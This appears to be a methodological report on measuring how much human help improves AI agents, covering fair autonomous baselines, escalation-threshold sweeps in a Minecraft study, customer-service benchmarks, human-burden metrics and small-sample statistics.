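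The leaderboard also has no new scores for agents with full information or without the tool, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. The full-information score has probably risen too. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark that supplied the coding tasks.

### A baseline near zero by design

HiL-Bench includes a task only if reference models without the asking tool passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model came close to 90% with all the answers supplied. These filters make sense for a test of whether agents know when to ask, because they remove tasks that an agent could pass by a lucky guess and tasks that it could not do even with the answers. But they also fix both ends of the scale in advance. The autonomous baseline is near zero because the first filter removes every task on which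 it would be higher.

The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how often real tasks need a human. Suppose one in five of a company's database requests contains gaps like these. The agent never completes those requests alone, but it completes 90% of them once it has the answers, and it completes 90% of the other requests unaided. Its autonomous baseline is 72%, and perfect questions would raise its success rate to 90%. Help would therefore add at most 18 percentage points across the whole workload, compared with 90 on tasks that had passed the benchmark's filters. To forecast its own results from the benchmark, the company has to know what share of its requests contain such gaps, which it can learn only by sampling them.

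Vijayvargiya and colleagues show what can happen without such a filter. They took 500 bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a set that human reviewers had already checked for completeness, and instructed GPT-4o to write a summary of each that was too abstract for a coding agent to solve the problem. Agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. Agents given only the summary still solved a good share of the problems.

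Letting models ask the user questions raised their success by at most 74% in relative terms, so every model working alone reached at least 57% (1/1.74) of the score it had when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4 made up for missing details by exploring the code at length and trying several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder relied on what it remembered of technical standards and sometimes assumed the right answer.

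Memorisation can also inflate a baseline. An agent that saw the original bug report or its solution in training doesn't need the missing details, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues list such leakage as a possible reason for some unaided successes. Scale AI used SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-Bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of the Verified problems. Using a company's private tasks avoids most of this problem.

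Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with vague reports written by real users, and found that the real reports more often included code snippets, error messages and steps to reproduce the fault. These details would give an agent working alone more information, so the summaries probably exaggerate the need for help in this respect.

### When the user is part of the task

Full autonomy has a clear meaning when an agent is given a complete bug report, because the agent has what it needs to start. When a customer's phone has no signal, however, the customer knows what is wrong and has the phone, so an agent without the customer has nothing to work on. For this reason, Wu and colleagues varied the level of human involvement only on coding and research tasks.

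*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a telecom benchmark built around this situation. The agent can look up the account and change settings on the company's side, and a simulated user operates a mock phone with its own tools, such as one that switches off airplane mode. A task succeeds if the phone works at the end. In the no-user condition, the agent receives a written ticket and operates the phone itself.

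GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks with a user and scored 18 points higher without one, while o4-mini scored 25 points higher without one. If the no-user agent counts as the autonomous baseline, the value of oversight is −18 points for GPT-4.1 and −25 points for o4-mini.

That would be a misreading, because the no-user agent has several other advantages. Its ticket states the criteria for success as well as the problem, and it can operate the phone directly instead of talking a user through the menus. It also avoids mistakes by the simulated user, which annotators found had prevented success in three of the 50 telecom conversations they checked. The comparison measures how much harder the task is when the agent must work through another person, as Barres and colleagues intended. Sierra's *𝜏²-bench*, an account by the company behind the benchmark, calls the two settings "solo" and "interactive"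 and likewise treats the difference as a measure of how hard collaboration is.

The sign of the difference can reverse on closely related tasks. Zhang and colleagues adapted the telecom tasks so that users reveal details only when asked. GPT-6 Astra scored 31.9 points higher when it could ask freely than under their No-ask condition, which keeps the user. The signs differ mainly because the original baseline gives the agent the user's knowledge and phone, while No-ask withholds the user's knowledge. The models also differ by more than a year of progress, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page now lists the original benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

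A tester can avoid the problem by separating the customer from the overseer, two roles that benchmarks often merge. The customer is part of the task and should be present in every condition. The overseer, such as a supervisor who approves refunds, provides the help that the threshold controls, and only this role should be removed from the baseline. When one person has both roles, like the traveller who wants economy and also has to approve the new booking, the tester has to list which exchanges to keep in the baseline and which to remove.

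### A checklist for a fair baseline

Changing only the possibility of help takes some care on both sides:

- Use the same model, tools and harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on one benchmark with a harness built on Claude Code than with the one used before, although corrections to the grading also contributed. If the assisted agent has a newer harness than the baseline, the tester may credit the human with the harness's work.

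- Write a prompt that suits an agent working alone. It should say that nobody will answer, and tell the agent to choose the likeliest reading of an unclear request and continue. Prompts deserve this attention because they can move scores a long way. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding harnesses, whose own question tools the agents hardly used. After the team strengthened the instructions and added another question tool, success rose from 7% to 53% in Codex and from 3% to 15% in Claude Code. If a tester tunes the assisted agent this carefully and merely switches off questions for the baseline, part of the measured value of oversight is really the value of tuning.

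- Give both agents the same time and computing budget, and make it large enough that neither often runs out. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching linked data, with a cap on its tool calls. On the larger of two test sets, 118 of 258 questions used up a budget of ten calls before the agent had answered, but only 11 used up a budget of 30. Accuracy rose sharply between those two settings and then levelled off. Asking can use up steps too: Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 65 steps alone and 75 with a user in the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. A tight limit could thus penalise either agent, and the tester should report how many runs hit it in each condition.

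- Run every task several times in both conditions, and score both by the same rule. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs alone and 60% with help, with the same chance on every task. The value of oversight is 30 points for a single run and 28 points on pass@3. If a task counts only when all three runs succeed, which is closer to what a customer expects from a reliable service, the value is 19 points. The tasks must match as well. Because Claude Sonnet 4's long explorations were expensive, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested it alone on only 100 of their 500 summaries.

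- Measure the baseline again with each new model. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects on which the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's was 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Center for AI Safety later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%. A new model may need less help, but it may also ask better questions and make more of the answers, so the value of oversight can move in either direction. The tester has to rerun the assisted system along with the baseline to find out which.

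## Running a threshold sweep: the Minecraft study

A tester with a fair baseline can sweep the threshold by running the assisted system at several settings to find where success falls. Wang and colleagues did this with their Minecraft agent in February 2026. Their main experiment compared the assisted and autonomous agents at n_max = 3, and a smaller sweep varied n_max on two tasks. Help made a very large difference on hard tasks. The sweep is harder to interpret because it doesn't show either task's success rate at the autonomous end.

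### The agent, its counter and its helper

MP5-core is a stripped-down version of an earlier Minecraft agent, MP5. Its planner, the language model Qwen-plus, splits a task into sub-tasks, and its controller, MineDreamer, carries them out using images from the game. Wang and colleagues removed the original MP5's access to the exact coordinates of resources and its ability to reuse successful plans from earlier runs. Without stored plans, the agent's memory stays fixed during the sweep.

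Working alone, the agent failed in ways that an experienced player could easily correct. Its planner called for mining stone with bare hands, although stone requires a pickaxe. In another example, the controller searched a treeless desert for wood until time ran out. An agent that has a pickaxe may also wander the surface because it hasn't learned to dig down for stone.

The agent asks for help when its count of failed sub-tasks exceeds the limit (n_fail > n_max). Wang and colleagues call this count "cumulative" in one place and "consecutive" in another, and which one they used could affect the results. For example, if n_max is three and an agent fails twice at each of seven sub-tasks before succeeding, a cumulative count triggers a request for help during the second sub-task, while a consecutive count never does because it resets after each success.

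The helper model that questions the expert is a version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 or 32 billion parameters. It can ask several questions and reason about each answer. The system then adds the helper's finished plan to the planner's instructions. The advice can also trigger a ready-made manoeuvre, such as moving forward for ten seconds to get out of a desert. Wang and colleagues trained the helper by reinforcement learning on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, so that it would learn to use an outside source of knowledge without training on Minecraft.

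### Results at one threshold

The 15 test tasks have three levels of difficulty, based on how many reasoning steps they require. Easy tasks, such as making a crafting table, take one to three steps. Medium tasks, such as making a wooden sword, take four or five, and hard ones, such as making a stone pickaxe, take six to nine. An agent that fails any step fails the whole task, and every trial starts in a newly generated world.

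Ten people with Minecraft experience served as the experts, and each completed one trial of all 15 tasks. To find out what the helper contributed, Wang and colleagues also tested a version without it, in which the expert read the agent's raw action log and gave advice directly.

| System | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Human time, hard | Total time, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
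| Autonomous agent | 100% | 64% | 10% | 0 s | not given |
| Expert reads raw log | 100% | 86% | 68% | 310 s | 1,514 s |
| Expert and 7B helper | 100% | 94% | 78% | 122 s | 1,326 s |
| Expert and 32B helper | 100% | 96% | 82% | 79 s | 1,266 s |

On easy tasks, human time was zero and all four systems averaged 251.4 seconds of running time, as expected if no run escalated. On hard tasks, the value of oversight with the larger helper was 72 percentage points. If the two systems behave identically until the first question, the earlier bound implies that at least 72% of the hard runs escalated.

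Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 runs at each difficulty level (ten experts times five tasks). If so, and if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is 4% to 21% for the autonomous agent on hard tasks and 69% to 90% for the best assisted system. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

The helper's own contribution to success is less certain. It scored 14 points higher than the raw log on hard tasks, but with 50 runs in each condition, the interval for that difference runs from about −3 to +30 points. The drop in human time from 310 seconds to 79 looks more convincing, although the table doesn't show how much the times varied between runs.

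### The sweep on two tasks

The sweep used the larger helper and one task each from the medium and hard levels. Success stayed at 100% on the wooden sword until n_max exceeded five, but dropped sharply on the stone pickaxe once n_max exceeded three. Human effort fell fastest at low values of n_max. On the stone pickaxe, raising n_max from one to three cut the human's share of the running time from nearly 30% to 10%. Wang and colleagues chose n_max = 3 for their main experiment because it kept success high and took only a modest amount of human time.

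The human's share of total time can overstate how much human time a looser threshold saves, because a looser threshold also lets the agent spend longer failing alone, which lengthens the run. If an expert spends 60 seconds on a ten-minute run, their share is 10%. If a looser threshold adds ten minutes of failed attempts before the agent asks for help, the share drops to 5%, even though the expert still spends 60 seconds.

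Running time also became more variable on the stone pickaxe task as n_max rose. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent may get lucky or become trapped in a long loop of failures. The escalation rule produces much of this spread, because each extra permitted failure delays help for a stuck agent but does not slow a lucky one. If a failure takes a minute, a stuck agent waits four minutes for help at n_max = 3 and eight minutes at n_max = 7.

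They attribute the drop in success to "irrecoverable" states, which the agent can't escape by correcting itself. That is plausible for a task with many dependent steps. But help that comes too late would produce a similar drop, as in the earlier model with ten attempts. Recording why each run ended, and how much time it had left when help arrived, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The sweep also doesn't include the same two tasks with escalation turned off, which would be its most important data point. The 64% and 10% in the main table are averages over whole difficulty levels. If the hard level has five equally weighted tasks and the average is 10%, the autonomous agent could make the stone pickaxe in anywhere from 0% to 50% of runs. Help could therefore account for all of the success on that task or for less than half of it.

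### The plateau in human time

The time humans spent on the stone pickaxe task fell as n_max rose, but levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues interpret this plateau as the "indispensable cognitive cost" of diagnosing and correcting gaps in the agent's knowledge, and conclude that some human involvement is essential for success on complex tasks.

This can't be true of the whole curve, because at n_max = ∞ the agent never asks for help and human time is zero. If the times are averages over all runs, the plateau must end at some higher threshold, probably outside the tested range.

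If the average covers only runs that escalated, the plateau may just be the length of a typical consultation. Suppose a consultation takes 55 seconds. If the share of runs that escalate drops from all of them to one in ten, the average human time over all runs falls from 55 seconds to 5.5, but the average over escalated runs stays at 55. An average over successful runs could also plateau, because on a hard task most of the successes may be runs that got help.

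A tester should therefore report the share of runs that escalate, the human time per run and per escalation, and how failed runs are counted in the averages. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), on robots that ask people for help, reports median times that include failed attempts. It warns that shorter times don't necessarily mean greater efficiency, because a person who gives up quickly also lowers the median.

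So the plateau is poor evidence that people are necessary. The autonomous agent's 10% success rate on hard tasks is much better evidence that people help, but it shows only that this agent rarely succeeded without help, not that the help had to come from a person.

### Human knowledge or extra reasoning

The results for hard tasks are 10% with neither the human nor the helper, 68% with the human alone, and 82% with both, but there is no result for the helper alone.

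That missing number determines how much the person adds to a system that already has the helper. If the helper alone would succeed 10% of the time, the person adds 72 percentage points. If it would succeed 60% of the time, the person adds only 22, and a business might prefer to do without the person. The raw-log result shows that people can help a great deal without the helper, but it doesn't show whether the helper could have replaced them.

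The helper could be useful in Minecraft even though it was trained on MuSiQue. Its base model, Qwen-2.5, had already been trained on large amounts of text, which may well have mentioned that stone requires a pickaxe. The helper also starts fresh on a problem that the planner has failed to solve several times, which could help even without new facts.

The missing condition would be easy to add by having the helper write a new plan after n_max failures with nobody to question, while keeping everything else the same. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) similarly compared a robot's learned policy alone with the same policy assisted by a team of language models that watched for failures and intervened. Both scored zero on eight trials of two tasks that required attaching parts, because control always returned to the policy, which couldn't do the precise step. The same result in Minecraft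 would have supported crediting the person with nearly all of the 72 points.

### How far the autonomous baseline has moved

The Minecraft study used models that were already dated by late 2026, and newer agents make stone tools reliably without human help. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) reports success rates of 96% on a group of stone-level tasks and 52% on iron-level ones. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-sized language models, and each obtained an iron pickaxe, which normally comes after the stone one, in 82% to 92% of runs. Given the materials for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, one of these models made both in all 30 trials.

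*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in about 27 hours with no human input. They died 605 times. A single run doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that making a stone pickaxe is well within an autonomous agent's abilities.

These agents control the game through software commands, whereas MP5-core works from images, so part of the improvement may come from the easier interface. Many Minecraft tools can also find buried blocks that the agent has never seen, so an agent using them hardly needs a human to tell it where to dig. When Yi and colleagues let tools do this, the three mid-sized models found a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% to 40% when the tools could use only what the agent had seen or touched.

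Agents that learn from video have also improved. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reports that its agent, Mirror, obtained diamonds at nearly eight times the rate of Dreamer V4, the previous best agent of its kind, when both learned from recordings alone.

A new sweep would need harder tasks, because help can't add much where the baseline is already near 100%. Finding diamonds would be a good candidate. Yi and colleagues had 30 people attempt that stage using the same tools as a model, with the same restrictions on what the tools could find. The people succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts and the model in 11, so a human could still help.

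### Designing a sounder sweep

The first requirement is to run the autonomous baseline on the same tasks as the rest of the sweep. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) does the equivalent for a game-playing agent that switches between trying to win and helping its human partner, with thresholds from 0, where the agent always helps, to 1, where it never does. A plot can include the endpoint even when the setting has no upper limit. Yi and colleagues varied how long an agent remembers a block it has seen, and included a setting in which it never forgets. Compared with their standard setting of 400 game ticks, a memory of 80 ticks lowered the score by 13.6 points, while a memory of 2,000 ticks or an unlimited one made no clear difference.

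The tester then has to choose the settings in between, and can use the log of would-be escalations from the autonomous runs as a guide. Suppose there are 100 runs, each of which can contain up to 12 failures. In 40 runs, the longest streak of failures is zero or one. In 15 it is two, in ten it is three, in five it is four, and in the remaining 30 it is twelve.

| n_max | Runs that would escalate |
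|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 4 to 11 | 30 |
| 12 or more | 0 |

The number of escalations changes at every setting up to four, so the tester should try each of them. Between four and eleven the same 30 runs escalate, but help arrives later as n_max rises, and at n_max = 11 it comes after the last attempt has failed. The tester therefore also needs a few settings in this range, such as six, eight and ten, to find where help starts to come too late.

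Every threshold setting should use the same tasks, worlds and random seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that sharing seeds makes a comparison more precise when the results under the two conditions are positively correlated, which is likely if some worlds are harder than others.

Suppose success falls from 80% to 60% between two thresholds, with 50 runs at each. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on the 20-point drop is about 17.5 points. If they are instead paired by world, and 22% of the pairs succeed only at the stricter threshold and 2% only at the looser one, the margin shrinks to about 12.4 points. Getting the same margin from independent runs would take twice as many. With human experts, a different person should handle each repeat of a world, because someone who has seen it before may remember where the stone is.

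Yi and colleagues used such a design to compare tools with and without access to hidden blocks. They ran each model five times per condition in each of ten worlds, calculated the difference between conditions in each world, and averaged the ten differences. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, access to hidden blocks raised the score by 37.2 points (95% interval 30.8 to 44.2), and the difference was positive in all ten worlds. If access had no effect, each world's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the probability that all ten had the same sign would be 2 in 1,024.

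The number of runs matters just as much. Wang and colleagues' main text doesn't state how many runs lie behind each point of their sweep. If each of the ten experts did one run per setting, every point would rest on ten runs. A suitable measure of the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n runs, its 95% limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

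| Runs | 95% interval if 80% succeed | 95% interval if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 93% to 100% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 96% to 100% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 99% to 100% |

With ten runs per point, the wooden sword's perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. A fall from eight successes to five would also be weak evidence of a real drop, since the interval for five out of ten is 24% to 76%. A tester needs about 80 independent runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 80% to 60%, and about 290 for a fall from 80% to 70%.

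The more familiar interval, the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with so few runs. After ten successes in ten runs, it has zero width, which implies that the agent can never fail. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that, even with 100 questions, these "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass/fail results.

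Even a Wilson interval is too narrow if the runs aren't independent. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that repeated attempts at related tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester runs five hard tasks ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. For a conclusion about hard tasks in general, those 50 runs provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones. D'Oro and colleagues recommend a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the tasks and then the runs within them, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Adding tasks usually helps more than repeating the same few.

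Some studies already report small samples carefully. *VoLo* (2026) tested each version of a robot system 42 times, with three matched starts on each of 14 tasks, and gave a Wilson interval for every success rate. Where the intervals for different versions overlapped heavily, it claimed no significant difference and noted that a larger sample would be needed.

A larger Minecraft sweep would be feasible. Five assisted settings and the autonomous endpoint, with 80 runs each, come to 480 runs. Wang and colleagues measured 79 seconds of human time per hard run, so the 400 assisted runs would take about nine hours of expert time. At 1,266 seconds per run, the agent would need about 170 hours for all 480 runs, but several copies could run in parallel.

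## Counting what the human's help costs

Plotting success against the escalation threshold doesn't allow a comparison between a Minecraft agent with a failure limit of three and a booking agent with a minimum confidence of 0.8, because the two thresholds have no common unit. Human effort is easier to compare. If two agents each use 30 seconds of a person's time per task, and on the same tasks this raises one agent's success rate by 20 percentage points and the other's by five, the first agent uses the help better, whatever rule triggers it.

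A tester still needs to plot success against the threshold, because the threshold is what the designer sets. A plot against human effort can also hide the effect of delay. In the earlier model with ten attempts, late help made success collapse while the number of questions hardly changed, so the collapse would seem to have no cause in a plot of success against questions asked.

### A control line for random escalation

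Some of the benefit of asking for help doesn't depend on when the agent asks. If help is useful on average, an agent that got it on randomly chosen tasks would also beat the autonomous baseline, so a good escalation rule has to do better than random choice.

The random-escalation control requires measuring only the autonomous baseline and the system with full help on every task. If a random share q of tasks gets full help and the rest get none, expected load and expected success both lie a fraction q of the way from their autonomous values to their full-help values. Plotting success against load for random escalation therefore gives a straight line from the autonomous point to the full-help point.

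In the invented airline trial, the agent gets 60 of 100 bookings right alone and 90 when it asks 50 questions. If it would get 92 right by asking about every booking, then asking about 50 at random would give 76, halfway between 60 and 92. So 16 of the 30 extra correct bookings would come from asking about any 50, and the other 14 from choosing which 50 to ask about. A rule that asked 50 questions and got fewer than 76 right would be worse than choosing at random.

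The line is straight only if each task gets either full help or none. If the agent asks at random moments within a task, the first answer may help much more than the eighth, so the tester has to run random asking as a separate control.

### Why a risk-coverage curve is not enough

Classifiers that may decline to answer have a similar-looking curve. Its horizontal axis is coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers, and its vertical axis is selective risk, the error rate on those cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and colleagues. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) traces it in the usual way, moving a confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and computing both numbers at each setting.

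The airline's agent keeps 50 bookings and gets 45 of them right, so its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 10%. Neither number depends on what happens to the 50 bookings that go to an employee. The success of the whole system does:

S = coverage × (1 − risk) + (1 − coverage) × h,

where h is the success rate on the escalated cases. If h is 90%, the system gets 90 bookings right. If the employee is careless and h is 50%, it gets 70 right, and the point on the risk-coverage curve is the same.

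The two curves share an endpoint. At full coverage the agent handles every task itself, so its selective risk is one minus its autonomous success rate, or 40% for the airline. At lower coverage, a low selective risk may just mean that the agent passes its hard cases to people who can't solve them either.

### Questions, seconds, steps and switches

Counting questions is easy, and it works with simulated users, who have no working time to measure. But it gives a one-word confirmation the same weight as a request to compare six flights. The number of seconds a person spends helping is closer to what an employer pays for, though it varies from person to person and usually omits the time it takes to get back to other work.

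Robotics has a measure that includes the interruption. In interactive imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying a human who takes the controls from time to time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

B = L × C + D.

C is the expected number of switches between robot and human control per attempt, counting both directions, and D is the expected number of actions by the human. L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions, so the human's total time is CL + D. A supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each needs 20L + 20, while one who takes over twice for ten actions each needs 4L + 20. If walking over to the robot and working out what is going on takes as long as five actions, L is 5 and the totals are 120 and 40.

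Hoque and colleagues tested this on a real robot smoothing, aligning and folding a piece of fabric. They kept the robot's skills fixed and compared two rules for handing over control. The older rule, SafeDAgger, returns control to the robot as soon as a classifier predicts that the robot would act much like the human. LazyDAgger compares the human's move with the one the robot would have made, and returns control only when the two are very close.

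| System | Successes in 10 trials | Switches, all trials | Human actions, all trials | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeDAgger rule | 2 | 53 | 34 | 53L + 34 |
| LazyDAgger rule | 8 | 21 | 43 | 21L + 43 |

LazyDAgger requires more human actions but fewer switches, so it takes less of the human's time overall if a switch takes longer than 0.28 of an action, as almost any real switch does. Ten trials per rule is a small sample, but if the rules were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur only about 2% of the time. The rule for ending help can evidently matter as much as the rule for requesting it, and a sweep that varies only the escalation threshold would not show this.

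*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), also by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, lets the supervisor choose the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help, say 1%, and computes the threshold from that. The algorithm scores every state the robot has visited for risk and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of states exceed it. It sets a threshold for novelty in the same way. A tester could use this method to space the settings of a sweep evenly by human effort. But the 1% applies to risk and novelty separately, so total requests can exceed it. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, together nearly twice the chosen 1%.

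The same work includes an unusually direct measure of how interruptions affect a person's other activity. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots and, whenever no robot needed them, played a card game that required remembering where matching pairs were. With SafeDAgger, they intervened 22.1 times on average and found 17.7 pairs. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times and found 33.0 pairs. The number of actions they took to control the robots fell by only 23%, from 234 to 179, so counting actions alone would have hidden most of the difference. The robots also completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 9.2 against 3.0.

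A person who has to decide when to step in must watch the agent even while it does well, and that watching is work too. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) therefore count every step that the expert has to monitor. In one driving simulation, an earlier method in which the expert chose when to intervene used about 400 expert actions, but the expert had to watch all 2,000 steps. Their method, AIM, lets the agent request help. It ran for 7,700 steps, about 1,900 of which involved the expert. When the trained agents then drove alone, the one trained with the earlier method reached its destination in 62% of tests, and the one trained with AIM did so in 82%.

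The expert in that study was a neural network, so the step counts don't measure how tiring the work would be for a person. The study also used the expert's help to train the agent to succeed alone later, whereas a threshold sweep measures how much help improves performance on the current task.

### A price for each question

Zhang and colleagues developed a cost for questions put to customers in text. Each optional question costs one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking:

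A = sum over questions of [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)].

Here r is a readability score from 0 to 20 and v is a value score from 0 to 10, both assigned by a language model. It gives a high v only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent's tools can't find it, the task requires it and the user can supply it. The model's input is the conversation up to the question, without the reply, so a useless reply doesn't lower the score of a sensible question. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units.

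To check the formula, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their cost scores. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, so a question count could not distinguish them. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher cost score more tiring in 75% of these pairs (95% interval 64.5% to 84.9%). In the other 60 pairs, where the counts differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time.

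Most of the agreement came from the value score. Used alone, it matched the annotators' judgments 73.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for reading effort and 56.7% for the number of words in the questions. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. The equal-count pairs all differed clearly in cost, which favours the formula, and the annotators read the conversations rather than taking part in them. The result supports using the cost to rank conversations, but it doesn't establish that two units are twice as tiring as one.

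### How much of the benefit a budget keeps

Zhang and colleagues used this measure to test eight models on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecom and online shopping, with three runs per task. A simulated customer began with a general request and was told to give details only when asked. The researchers limited the agents to zero, one, two or three optional questions, or set no limit.

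Compared with unlimited asking, limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on the human's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward, the benchmark's score for the finished task, but they would have earned much of it without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that asking adds.

These figures are enough to calculate the baseline, which is the score of an agent that asks nothing. An agent with unlimited questions scores 49.4 out of 100, and one limited to a single question scores 7.1 points less. The single question keeps 49% of the gain from asking, so the 7.1 points are the other 51%. The whole gain is therefore 7.1 / 0.51, or about 13.9 points, and the baseline is about 49.4 − 13.9 = 35.5. The detailed results give 35.4.

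| Budget | Attention cost per session | Reward | Random line at the same cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 39.2 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 4.4 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The agent that never asks for help earns 72% of the total reward. Reporting results as a share of total reward therefore overstates how much of the benefit of asking each budget preserves, especially when help adds little. If an agent scored 90 alone and 95 with unlimited questions, a budget that lost the entire benefit of asking would still earn about 95% of the total reward. Testers should subtract the score without help before reporting how much a threshold preserves.

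Even so, all three budgets score two to three points above the random line in the table, which shows what an agent would score by flipping a weighted coin before each session to decide between unlimited questions and none. A budget of one question gives about half the gain of unlimited questions and uses about a quarter as much of the human's attention. That budget gains 5.8 points per unit of attention, while questions beyond the third add only 1.8 points per unit.

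The average combines results that vary widely by type of task. In online shopping, a budget of one question keeps 93% of the gain, because a shopper can give size, colour and price limit in one reply. In the other three domains, it keeps only 20% to 35%. The budget limits messages, and the average message contains about two separate questions, so a budget of "one question" can allow more than one.

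The 14-point gain is measured against a zero-question endpoint that isn't complete autonomy, because the exchanges that company policy requires remain. With a budget of one, the average session contained 3.7 required exchanges and only 0.84 optional questions. Counting each required exchange as one unit reduces the savings from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%. The agents also had no instructions designed for working without questions, so a properly tuned baseline might score above 35.4, which would make the gain smaller.

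### Some models ask much better than others

The reward per unit of attention is the gain from asking for help divided by the human attention used. It varies almost tenfold across the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Reward, no questions | Reward, unlimited | Attention cost, unlimited | Points gained per unit, unlimited | Points gained per unit, budget of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
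| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 2.95 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 4.08 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 4.49 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 4.29 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 7.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 3.31 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Models that ask more often don't necessarily gain more. Grok 4.3 uses more than twice as much human attention as GPT-6 Astra but gains 14.5 points, compared with Astra's 23. Skill at the task doesn't predict skill at asking either. Grok 4.3 has the second-highest score without questions but ranks sixth in points gained per unit of attention. A tester who replaces the model therefore can't assume that the old threshold will require the same amount of human effort.

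Small differences between companies' models deserve some caution because an OpenAI model scored the questions, and its readability scores favoured OpenAI's models slightly more than the human annotators' scores did. That bias is much too small to explain the lead of the top two models, one of which is a Grok model.

### Moving the whole curve with a better trigger

Relaxing the threshold moves a system along its curve, saving human effort but lowering success. A better escalation rule can raise the curve, so that the same effort brings more success. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, although the helper in their experiments was another AI system rather than a person.

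The agent, a small language model, had to find objects and carry out household tasks in a simulated home. In the harder tasks, the instructions were ambiguous and people might move things. At each step the agent could call on a better-trained version of the same model.

| When help comes | Average interventions per task | Success on the harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30% |
| When estimated difficulty passes a threshold | 1.0 | 42.5% |
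| At random steps | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| When a trained trigger requests it | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

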